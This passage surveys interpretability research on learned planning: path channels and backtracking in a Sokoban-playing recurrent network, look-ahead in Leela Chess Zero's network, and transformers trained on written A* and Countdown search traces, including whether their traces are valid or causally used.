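| 3 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a level with two equally good routes. Both were already visible at the second tick, because the encoder's kernels reach several squares. One route won at the box's square at the sixth tick, and the other then faded. When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the kernels looked as if they suppressed the losing route and removing them had the expected effect.

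### Backing out of a dead end

A route can also fail before it connects. Taufeeque and colleagues followed one such case on a 20×20 level, where a route grew backward from the target. At a junction it could continue straight or turn. It continued straight because the kernels for that direction were stronger, but that path led to a bend and then to a wall.

The negative value at the wall stopped the route, then spread back along the squares the route had just covered, because extension kernels pass on negative activations as well as positive ones. This weakened the straight branch at the junction until it no longer suppressed the turn. The route then grew along the new branch and met the one coming from the box.

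To check this, the researchers made the activations near the wall positive. The network then planned a route straight through the wall instead of backing out. They repeated the test on positions from 512 levels, choosing cases in which a planned square had lost more than half of its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Forcing the neighbour to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the fact that short-term channels also use negative numbers for other purposes, such as the competition between directions. That may be right, but they did not exclude those cases and measure again.

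This backtracking has the same purpose as backtracking in depth-first search, but the network keeps no stack of untried junctions. It can return to the junction only because the kernels activate the other branch again as soon as the first one weakens.

The account also led to a fix for larger boards. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, counting the outer walls, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they connected. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2. Because the network's output layers accept only the original size, a small probe chose the moves on larger boards. The network had previously failed on zigzag levels above 15×15 squares, but with this change it could solve them up to 25×25, along with versions of the backtracking level up to 40×40. At a factor of 1.4, a plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack.

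### Bidirectional search without board states

Like bidirectional search, the network grows its routes from both ends and joins them. Bush and colleagues saw this in the changing arrows, and Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels for both directions in a separately trained network.

In a textbook bidirectional search of Sokoban, each vertex of the graph is a complete arrangement of the player and all the boxes, and the backward half starts from solved boards and undoes pushes. An empty 8×8 room with four boxes already has about 38 million arrangements. The DRC has only 9,600 numbers (96 channels on a 10×10 grid). It uses them to plan a route for each box separately and overlay the routes on a single board, rather than to list arrangements.

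This saves a lot of memory, but two routes that each work alone may conflict. The long-term channels help when boxes use the same square at different times, and Bush and colleagues saw plans change when two boxes conflicted. However, the network sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to a second and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch.

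The network also has no frontier in the usual sense. A route's open end is the last square with a strong activation, and the kernels keep updating all the earlier squares. The search spreads unevenly, because routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets when these are within 10 to 15 squares of each other. This looks like the effect of a heuristic, but nobody has identified the channels or kernels responsible.

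### Activations in place of values

Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the path channels with a value function. A path channel's activation at a square is closest to the textbook quantity Q(s, a), the score that value iteration gives to an action in a state. Here the state is the box's square and the action is the push. A bad outcome further along the route lowers the activation, and the plan uses the direction with the highest activation.

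The network partly resembles value iteration. In value iteration, information flows only from later states to earlier ones, but the extension kernels carry it in both directions, so a problem at the start of a route also weakens its end. Each activation depends on the balance of support and suppression along the route, and no rule assigns it an expected reward.

The activations also don't seem to record how long a route is. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach the target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13, and wrote both routes into the starting hidden state, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose final stretch gave it a higher activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one. Value iteration with a penalty of 0.1 per step would have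 selected the shorter route both times.

The network nevertheless usually takes short routes, because they tend to connect first. A route grows by one square per convolution, and once it is complete, the winner-takes-all mechanism removes the alternatives. Breadth-first search finds short routes for much the same reason, without storing distances. But the network's straight routes have an advantage over winding ones, so the first route to connect with a strong activation isn't always the shortest.

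A single artificial level is limited evidence for this. The researchers wrote most of each route into the hidden state themselves, which may have removed differences that would have built up as the routes grew. On large boards, activations fade with distance, so route length could still have some influence in normal play.

The researchers' descriptions have become more cautious. The first version of the paper has "a transition model and value function" in its title and calls the network a mesa-optimizer. The version published at a conference in 2026, retitled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), describes the kernels as "part of a learned transition model" and the procedure as a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm". Its abstract no longer mentions a value function, although their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that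 plans*, still list "sort of a value function" among the findings.

The new wording fits the evidence better. The kernels encode where a pushed box goes, but not how the push changes the rest of the board. The experiments show that activations determine which route the network chooses, but not that they estimate the reward from each route.

### What the weights leave unexplained

The clean patterns for extending a route appear in averages over many kernels. Many of the individual kernels that extend box-down routes show the expected pattern, but most don't. The average may well capture what the kernels do together, since they all add to the same routes. But an explanation based on averages is weaker than one that covers every connection, such as the one for the ten-connection Bellman-Ford circuit that He and colleagues found.

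Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to write the algorithm as an explicit causal graph, which would have allowed a test like Brinkmann and colleagues' causal scrubbing. They report that this did not work well for their network, and neither did pruning, sparse autoencoders or automated circuit discovery. They therefore tested the parts one at a time, and there is no score for how often the whole procedure would choose the same moves as the network.

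Twenty-one channels still have no label. They probably affect the player's moves only through the path channels, but the network appears to use them more on difficult levels, so they may hold some of its most useful heuristics. Slightly changing an obstacle or moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan the network follows, and the researchers could not find out why.

Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered only one network. They are fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban in this way learned the same algorithm, because independently trained ones perform similarly and also benefit from extra computation. But networks with different mechanisms could share both features. Bush and colleagues provide better evidence, because they saw routes growing from both ends in their own network, although they didn't trace the kernels behind them.

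## Look-ahead in a chess network compared with tree search

Unlike the Sokoban network, the network in Leela Chess Zero can't carry a plan over from one move to the next. It processes each position in one pass through 15 layers, and the Monte Carlo tree search runs outside it. Doing some search inside the network can still help with its training task, because its policy output, which proposes moves, is trained to predict how the tree search will divide its visits among them. A bot that played the proposed moves without tree search reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

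To do a tree search in one pass, the network would need:

- several candidate moves
- the positions that follow from each candidate, including those after the opponent's replies
- an evaluation of those positions
- a backup, which carries the evaluations back to the current position and takes the opponent's best replies into account
- a choice of move that depends on the result

A network could also follow a single line of play and use it in choosing the first move. That would be look-ahead but not search, because the network would have no other lines to compare it with.

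### Two turns ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested Leela's network on positions that seemed likely to require look-ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line. They discarded puzzles that Leela's network got wrong, as well as puzzles that a much smaller network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, which left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6 (the first move), a black pawn has to capture it (the second), and White's rook gives checkmate from h4 (the third).

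For each puzzle, the researchers found a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move for Leela's network but barely affected the small network's output. They then patched in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability Leela's network assigns to the winning move.

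At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55. In later layers, the first move's landing square mattered most.

Information therefore seems to pass from h4 to g6. Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, carries some of it. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that brings information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, removing the one weight lowered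 the log odds by less than 1.5, so either the information has other routes or those puzzles depend less on it.

Other heads may help work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the network's 360 heads attend along the paths of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could find what it would attack from there. The researchers stopped the heads for the moving piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, except to the square the piece came from. In puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or using a random square, had little effect.

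A bilinear probe given the first move's landing square identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

The choice of puzzles affects these results, however. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

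### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network with puzzles grouped by which moves land on the same square. Among the three-move puzzles, L12H12 stood out only when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, had a similar role in longer lines without checkmate.

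The look-ahead extended beyond the third move. In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect, and L12H12 sometimes carried information from there directly to the first move's square. The third and fifth moves' squares both mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the player's previous square, and least when the player was capturing on the square the opponent had just moved to. This shared pattern suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths, although a few groups didn't fit. The evidence was faint for the seventh move, where patching had a small effect and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network.

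Probes could identify the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching the landing squares of those moves had no significant direct effect unless the player also moved to those squares. Jenner and colleagues had found the same for the second move. They suggested that the reply might be obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. Either explanation could be true, but a tree search has to find the replies that refute a move, and puzzles with one obvious reply can't show whether the network does this.

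To test whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it was divided between two first moves, each with a predictable continuation. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified, and the groups in the published plots contained 36 to 111 puzzles. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The attention head L12H12 seemed to handle the lines separately, carrying information from each third move to the first move of the same line.

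This is evidence that two lines affect the output at once, but not that the network compares them before its final step. Output probabilities have to add up to 100%, so lowering the score of one move raises the probability of the other. If two moves have 50% each and a patch lowers one score by 1, the other move rises to 73% although its own score hasn't changed. A tree search also ends by comparing scores, so this final step would be enough to match the last item on the list, but not the comparisons that a search makes further down the tree, such as between two replies.

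### Correct moves that later layers override

Sandmann and colleagues read a provisional move from every layer by removing the contributions of all later layers and applying the usual policy output. They call a puzzle "forgotten" if its solution is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using criteria based on Jenner and colleagues' selection. In one forgotten puzzle, the winning move, a rook sacrifice, had a probability of 88% after layer 10, 61% after layer 13 (the second-to-last layer), and 12% in the final output. A safer rook move that only keeps the game about level had 40% in the final output.

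The look-ahead mechanism seems to work normally on forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

But the middle layers might have ranked some of these moves first for other reasons. Most of the solutions are checks or captures, and the earlier layers already favour aggressive moves. Sandmann and colleagues therefore examined 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. Cutting the corresponding weight in another head as well raised this to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when they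 cut each head's strongest other weight. These percentages are lower bounds on the share of solutions that depended on look-ahead, because information could still arrive by other routes, but many solutions may not have depended on it.

The final output replaced the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of forgotten puzzles. To find out whether a preference for safe play was responsible, the researchers used the king-safety and threat formulas from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. They calculated a direction in the hidden state that strengthens the preference for reducing threats, then pushed the activations after layer 13 the opposite way. This recovered the solution in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, even though the researchers had chosen the strength of the push on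 a different set.

On that other set, of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the push and failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles whose solution had never been the top choice at any layer. Besides uncovering discarded solutions, the push therefore makes aggressive moves more likely in general, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often aggressive. Random directions helped much less, which is good evidence that the preference for safety contributes to the override, but look-ahead may not have found all of the solutions in the 71.7%.

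When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The training objective therefore doesn't seem to be at fault, since the network would have learned to play these moves if the positions had come up in training. The network seems to have learned a preference that is usually sensible, and to follow it even in rare positions where it's wrong.

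Finding a mechanism is not enough to predict the network's behaviour. The look-ahead heads work on the forgotten puzzles too, but the network plays the winning move in none of them. The errors alone would wrongly suggest that the network has no look-ahead, because about half of the forgotten puzzles that end in checkmate are mates in two, which any reliable search of that depth would find.

If researchers score an interchange intervention only on the final move, they could miss a search whose result the last layer overrides. It would be fairer to score the provisional moves too, and then work out separately how later layers combine the search result with other preferences.

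### Which parts of a tree search have support

Evaluation and backup are the weakest parts of the case for an internal tree search. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output (its prediction of the game's result) gave an average win probability of 75.6% for the positions after the correct moves, but only 21.6% for the puzzle positions themselves. A search that had tried the correct move and evaluated the result should have passed the higher figure back to the puzzle position.

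The lower figure is close to the win probability implied by the network's own choice of moves. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the win probabilities after every legal move, weighting each by the probability that the network would play that move, and got 23.0%. The value output thus seems to reflect how the network would play, including its mistakes. However, it reads only the last layer, so it could miss an evaluation that is present in the middle layers but removed by the override.

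| Requirement | Kind of evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Several candidate moves | Causal, from small samples | Two lines affect the output at once |
| The player's later moves | Causal | Clear for the third move, often for the fifth, faint for the seventh |
| The opponent's replies | Decoding only | Probes find the expected reply |
| The resulting positions | Causal, but indirect | Blocking the heads for the moving piece lowers the odds of the correct move |
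| Evaluations of those positions | None | The value output evaluates only positions it receives as input |
| Backup to the current position | Causal for the transfer, none for a value | L12H12 carries information back, but it may not be an evaluation |
| A choice that depends on the result | Causal | Patching later squares changes the odds of the first move, though the last layers can override it |

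The entry for resulting positions goes beyond the evidence, because Jenner and colleagues and Cruz looked for future moves, not complete boards. In the example, a complete board after Black's reply would include a black pawn on g6. Their experiments also give no sign of the features specific to Monte Carlo tree search, such as visit counts or repeated passes from the top of the tree. The evidence supports look-ahead along one line, and perhaps along two in parallel, but falls well short of showing tree search.

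### Learned patterns for forcing lines

Cruz acknowledges that the look-ahead results can't settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. Leela learned from a huge number of games and could have stored common forcing lines as patterns. One pattern might link a knight sacrifice on g6 to a rook check on h4 whenever certain pieces surround the king. A network that recognised it would need information from h4 to recommend the move to g6, so patching h4 or cutting the connection between the squares would disrupt that recommendation. A probe could decode the third move from the same pattern. The rook heads would also be useful, because the pattern applies only if the rook can reach h4 and attack the king from there.

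Jenner and colleagues used a small network to select puzzles, but this rules out only patterns simple enough for that network to have learned. A larger network could store many more. One would also expect a collection of specialised patterns to produce the differences between groups of puzzles, and between lines with and without checkmate. The reuse of L12H12 at different depths fits a general procedure better, though a pattern defined by the relation between squares could also apply at several points in a line.

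As Cruz suggests, unfamiliar positions could help separate the explanations. Cruz constructed positions with two different mates in two, which did not turn up in the analysis of the Lichess puzzles. The network sometimes chose neither mate. In one such position, L12H12 still attended weakly to the squares of both. This slightly favours look-ahead, and the wrong move is only weak evidence against it, since later layers may have overridden the solution. But a few handmade positions are not enough to decide between the explanations.

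Cruz also suggests testing the network on chess with slightly changed rules. The result would be harder to interpret because the heads that follow piece movements have fixed weights, so even a network with real look-ahead would keep computing moves under the old rules.

A sharper test would change the opponent's reply inside the network. Suppose Black can capture the knight with either of two pawns, and each capture calls for a different third move. If the network works through the line step by step, replacing one reply with the other in its hidden state should change the third move a probe finds, and then the score of the first move. If the network has stored the whole line as one pattern, there may be no separate reply to replace, and the swap should only weaken the pattern. This test needs puzzles with more than one plausible reply, which Jenner and colleagues designed their selection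 to exclude.

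## Models trained on written search traces

A model trained on search traces, or written records of a search, writes out a search before giving its answer. The reference algorithm supplies the training text, so researchers can check every line the model writes against the algorithm's rules. They can't check Coconut's continuous thoughts this way because those are vectors, not text. The chess network outputs only a move and a predicted result, so researchers had to infer its look-ahead from probes and patches.

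### An A* search as text

Suppose the six-junction maze lies on a row of squares, with C at x = 0, A at 1, S at 2, B at 3, D at 4 and G at 5, all at y = 0. In the format of Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), whose paper is called *Beyond A\**, an A* search from S to G looks like this:

```
create 2 0 c0 c3
close  2 0 c0 c3
create 1 0 c1 c4
create 3 0 c1 c2
close  3 0 c1 c2
create 4 0 c2 c1
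close  4 0 c2 c1
create 5 0 c3 c0
close  5 0 c3 c0
plan   2 0
plan   3 0
plan   4 0
plan   5 0
```

"Create" adds a junction to the frontier, and "close" moves it to the set of junctions already searched. The next two numbers are the junction's coordinates. The two numbers marked with a "c" are the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost, which is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. After creating A and B, the search closes B, which has the lower total cost. The last four lines give the route.

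Each word or number is one token, so the trace takes 45 tokens and the plan 12. The model reads a description of the maze and learns to predict the trace and plan one token at a time. To choose which junction to close next, it has to find the one with the lowest total cost, but the earlier lines already list the candidates and their costs. The text can serve as the algorithm's memory, so the network only has to compute one step at a time.

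### Searchformer and Stream of Search

Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on mazes and Sokoban levels. Some learned to write a trace of A* search and then a plan, while others learned to write only the plan. The models that wrote traces did better, even when they were five to ten times smaller and had a tenth of the training data. In one version of the maze task, A* broke ties by a fixed rule, so each maze had only one correct trace. On more than 90% of test mazes, the models reproduced the trace and plan exactly, although the sequences were often thousands of tokens long.

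The researchers then trained a model to search in fewer steps than A*. They started with a model trained on A* traces with random tie-breaking, so it could write different traces for the same problem. They sampled several traces for each training problem. If one was shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal plan, it replaced the original in the training data. Fine-tuning on the new data produced Searchformer, which found optimal plans for 93.7% of unseen Sokoban levels, using up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program.

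In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) object to the idea that Searchformer improves on A*, since A* provably finds an optimal route. The objection is fair if "improves" refers to the whole algorithm. A* keeps searching until no better route is possible, whereas Searchformer gives no such guarantee and failed to find an optimal plan for 6.3% of the levels. Searchformer's traces are shorter than A*'s, but each token requires a pass through the network, and the network might also do some of the search without writing it down. Lehnert and colleagues themselves write that Searchformer no longer imitates A*.

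In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by computing 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. The training traces came from 12 variants of breadth-first and depth-first search, and 43% of them never reached the target. The model still solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for a model trained only on correct solutions.

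To find out which strategy the model had learned, the researchers compared the sets of states that the model and each program visited, T₁ and T₂:

overlap = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / max(|T₁|, |T₂|)

The average overlap was highest with a variant of depth-first search (0.57) and lowest with a variant of breadth-first search (0.27). Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't predominantly use any one strategy, but it may still follow a single strategy on each problem. A model that picked one of the 12 strategies at random each time and executed it perfectly would also match none of them closely on average. Comparing each trace with the strategy that fits it best would be more informative.

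After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models solved about 4% of 10,000 problems on which all 12 strategies had failed. They must have departed from the strategies to do so, since faithfully following any one of them would have failed. Some of these departures could have been lucky mistakes rather than a better strategy.

### Three claims about a trace

A search trace might support any of three claims:

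- **The text follows the algorithm.** A program can check this by replaying the trace.
- **The text causes the answer.** To test this, an experimenter has to change the text and see whether the answer changes with it.
- **The network computes the algorithm inside.** This requires evidence about the hidden state or the weights.

Whether a model writes a correct search trace, whether it uses that trace to produce its answer, and whether its internals represent the search are separate questions. A model could write a perfect A* trace but compute the route from the maze description without using the trace. It could also copy the right route from a trace that contains a mistake elsewhere. Even if the model relies on a correct trace, the frontier may exist only in the text, with the network computing one step at a time.

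An experimenter could test whether the text causes the answer by giving the model the description of the original six-junction maze, followed by a finished trace from the maze in which C and G trade places. A model that takes its route from the trace would go from S to A, while one that does not use the trace would go from S to B. This is an interchange intervention on the text, and it needs no alignment map because the algorithm's variables are written out.

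### Right answers after invalid traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) checked whether the text follows the algorithm. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 squares with correct A* traces. One model learned from loop-free mazes made by Wilson's algorithm. Another learned from Searchformer-style mazes, which have randomly placed walls and may contain loops.

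A program replayed each trace and marked it invalid at the first error, such as a malformed line, a step into a wall or closing a square that wasn't on the frontier. To be valid, the trace also had to reach the goal and imply the plan the model gave. A plan counted as correct if it was a legal route to the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

On new Wilson mazes, 79.9% of the first model's plans were correct, and 97.7% of those followed a valid trace. The second model gave correct plans for 56.2% of new Searchformer-style mazes, but only 81.1% of those followed a valid trace. The researchers also tested Lehnert and colleagues' own maze models and found a significant number of correct plans that followed invalid traces at every model size.

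The mismatch grew when the problems were harder than those in training. Another model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long:

| Length of the A* trace | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 tokens | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

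A* would solve all of these mazes. The model imitates it well on familiar problems but hasn't learned a procedure that works equally well on longer ones. On new Wilson mazes, the model trained on 500,000 Wilson mazes wrote longer traces for harder mazes, as A* does. The rank correlation between its trace lengths and A*'s was 0.98 on these mazes but 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes, none of which it solved.

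The validity test rejects a trace of thousands of tokens for one malformed line, but the published list of errors doesn't include closing the wrong frontier square. On the six-junction maze, the program would apparently accept a trace that closed A and C before B, as depth-first search does. A valid trace is therefore a legal graph search, but it may not be an A* search. Lehnert and colleagues' exact matches are better evidence for A* in particular.

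The replay also gives some evidence about whether the trace causes the plan. Across all the test mazes, 8.24% of the Wilson model's responses contained a legal trace that reached the goal, followed by a different plan from the one it implied. In 42.6%, the trace was legal and the plan matched, so the model departed from a legal, complete trace about one time in six. The matches don't prove that the model read its plan from the trace, since it could have found the same route again without using it.

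### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained models on swapped traces. Each training example still paired a maze with its correct plan, but the trace between them came from a different, randomly chosen maze. Such a trace has the right format but no information about the route. The percentages of correct plans were:

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
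|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, plans only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Each column corresponds to one way of generating the test mazes. The first three produce mazes without loops, and the last two produce more open, cave-like ones.

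The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually did at least as well as those trained on correct ones. Their advantage on Searchformer-style mazes persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different initial weights. There, 86.8% of their plans were correct, compared with 64.9% for the models trained on correct traces. The lenient criterion may explain some of the high scores on open mazes, where many routes count as correct, but it can't explain the results on Wilson mazes, where the model trained on swapped traces scored 83.3% and the one trained only on plans scored 10.0%.

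A model can benefit greatly from writing a trace even if the trace has nothing to do with its maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. As they swapped a larger share of the traces in a set of 50,000 mazes, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the tokens act as a scaffold that helps the model fit the solutions. The extra tokens might also give the network more hidden states for working out the route, much as Brinkmann and colleagues' network stored partial paths at positions it no longer needed. Probes and patches at the trace tokens could test this, but Valmeekam and colleagues compared only outputs.

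The experiment shows that correct traces aren't necessary for high accuracy. It doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them, because the two kinds of model had different training data and may have learned different methods. Copying the route from the trace is a useful strategy when the traces are correct, but it would almost always fail when they are swapped. To find out what a normally trained model does with its trace, one would have to edit that model's trace.

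Results from a pretrained model suggest that the content of the traces matters more. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the traces written as English sentences. On mazes generated by depth-first search, the model produced correct plans 99.3% of the time after training on correct traces, 76.6% after training on swapped ones and 78.2% after training on plans alone. Correct traces led to better results than swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, while swapped traces led to better results than plans alone on only one (0.7% against 0.2%). Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the others, but that seems generous. They also warn that the model may have seen maze problems before.

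### Reinforcement learning and the departure from depth-first search

Companies often train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several responses to each problem and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Accuracy rose in most tests, but trace validity didn't. The model trained on correct Searchformer-style traces went from 56.2% to 89.1% correct plans on that kind of maze, while the share of those plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model's traces stayed about 98% valid on Wilson mazes. The model trained on swapped Wilson traces reached 99.5% accuracy on the same mazes but still produced no valid traces.

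Validity may have dropped partly because the model began abbreviating its traces. Over the same training, the share of the Searchformer-style model's responses whose first error was closing a square that wasn't on the frontier rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. A model that omitted some "create" lines would make this error even if it was still searching sensibly. The published error counts are consistent with either abbreviation or a breakdown of the search.

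In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) studied a similar change in Countdown. They trained a model with 17 million parameters on traces from one depth-first search program. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model solved nearly 70% of 200 test problems, although the program had solved only 57% of the problems used to make the training data. GRPO used the same problems as the earlier training, so the gain can't come from new problems.

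The researchers measured the change in strategy by counting mistakes, the wrong end points a search reaches before finding the solution. For each number of allowed mistakes, they listed the problems the model solved and those depth-first search solved. They compared the two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was high before GRPO and lower afterwards, which they took as evidence of a new strategy.

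Part of that fall could come from higher accuracy alone. If depth-first search solves 114 of the 200 problems and the model solves all of those plus 26 more, the index is 114/140, or 0.81. The index also compares only which problems each search solved. Gandhi and colleagues' overlap measure, which compares the states visited, would test more directly whether the search itself had changed. Still, the model found solutions that the program missed, so it can't just be executing the program more accurately.

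Before GRPO, the model seems to have imitated its training traces closely. Making it larger, up to 144 million parameters, didn't improve its accuracy on Countdown, presumably because it was already close to the limit set by the depth-first traces. Qin and colleagues also trained a model on traces with one step left out, and it did better than the model trained on full traces. This suggests that the network can compute at least one step of the search without writing it, so even for these models the text may not record the whole search.

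### What a transformer needs to compute each step

If the text serves as the search's memory, the network has to choose the next step from what is already written. Several theoretical results from 2026 describe how a transformer could do this.

Ma and Sojoudi ask how large a transformer has to be to choose the next vertex in a depth-first search. They measure a layer's size as the number of attention heads times the width times the number of bits per value. On dense graphs with N vertices, a single layer needs a size that grows at least as fast as N², while two layers can do it with a size that grows as N log N.

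The difference arises because the prompt writes the edge from B to D as the token for B followed by the token for D. With two layers, the first can copy B onto the token for D, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' network, and the second can then find the edge by its source. With only one layer, the token for D doesn't yet contain its source when the final position reads it. In the worst case, that position has to receive enough information to answer a question about any edge in the graph. This is a limit on width, not on the number of parameters or the running time.

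More layers let the network look ahead before it writes the next vertex. With k ≥ 3 layers, Ma and Sojoudi's construction looks ahead 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ edges, which is 2 edges with three layers, 3 with four, 5 with five and 9 with six. On the six-junction maze, a look-ahead of three edges reaches from S to G, so the network could go straight to B instead of exploring A and C first. But a longer look-ahead doesn't guarantee a shorter search on every graph, because the goal may still lie beyond it.

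A transformer can also learn depth-first search from rewards, without any example traces. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified network. The network explores a tree, but its input is the record of its moves so far, not the whole tree. At each node, it can move to a child or back to the parent. It gets a reward only when it reaches a hidden goal at one of the leaves.

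Two attention heads are enough. One looks up the moves the network has already tried at the current node and lowers their scores. The other reads whether the node is a failed leaf, in which case it favours going up, or an inner node, in which case it favours going down. For an inner node with two children, illustrative weights give these scores:

| Already tried at this node | First child | Second child | Up |
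|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| First child | −95 | 5 | −10 |
| Both children | −45 | −45 | −10 |

The network tries one child at random, then the other, and returns to the parent when both have failed. The penalty of 100 is split between the two children in the last row because attention averages over the moves it finds. The network doesn't need a separate stack because the record of its moves shows which branches it hasn't tried.

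Yang and colleagues prove that the network learns this mechanism in two stages during training. On trees one level deep, it learns to leave failed leaves and avoid repeating moves. On trees two levels deep, it learns to leave an inner node once it has tried all the children. It can then search deeper trees without further training. However, the researchers fixed in advance that one head compares nodes and the other compares labels, and they ended any attempt with a repeated move without a reward. Both choices make depth-first search much easier to learn than it would be for an ordinary language model.

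Monte Carlo tree search requires more bookkeeping because it tracks visit counts and average results. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer can choose the next state with exactly the same probabilities as a variant of this search that skips fully explored branches. The transformer reads the whole search so far, including an estimated value for every state visited. The number of layers stays fixed as the search gets longer, but the width has to grow in proportion to the number of steps and the number of branches per state.

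The proof uses a simplified transformer whose layers can apply any function to each token, far more than a real layer can do. But Kim and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers from scratch to approximate the same strategies, with some success on longer searches and deeper trees than those in training. Without special training, Qwen3-8B did no better than choosing frontier states at random, and did worse when it reasoned in writing first. Fine-tuning it on search traces improved its results.

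In all these tests, the transformer only had to choose which state to visit next. The environment supplied the new states, and their values came from outside the search record the transformer had to interpret.

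## Learned path-finding procedures with no textbook counterpart

Sometimes a network's computation matches none of the algorithms researchers considered. The network may have learned a new algorithm, or a known one that they overlooked. The Sokoban network's computation still resembles bidirectional search despite some differences, but those of the networks below are harder to match to a known algorithm.

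### Finding paths with the spectrum of a graph

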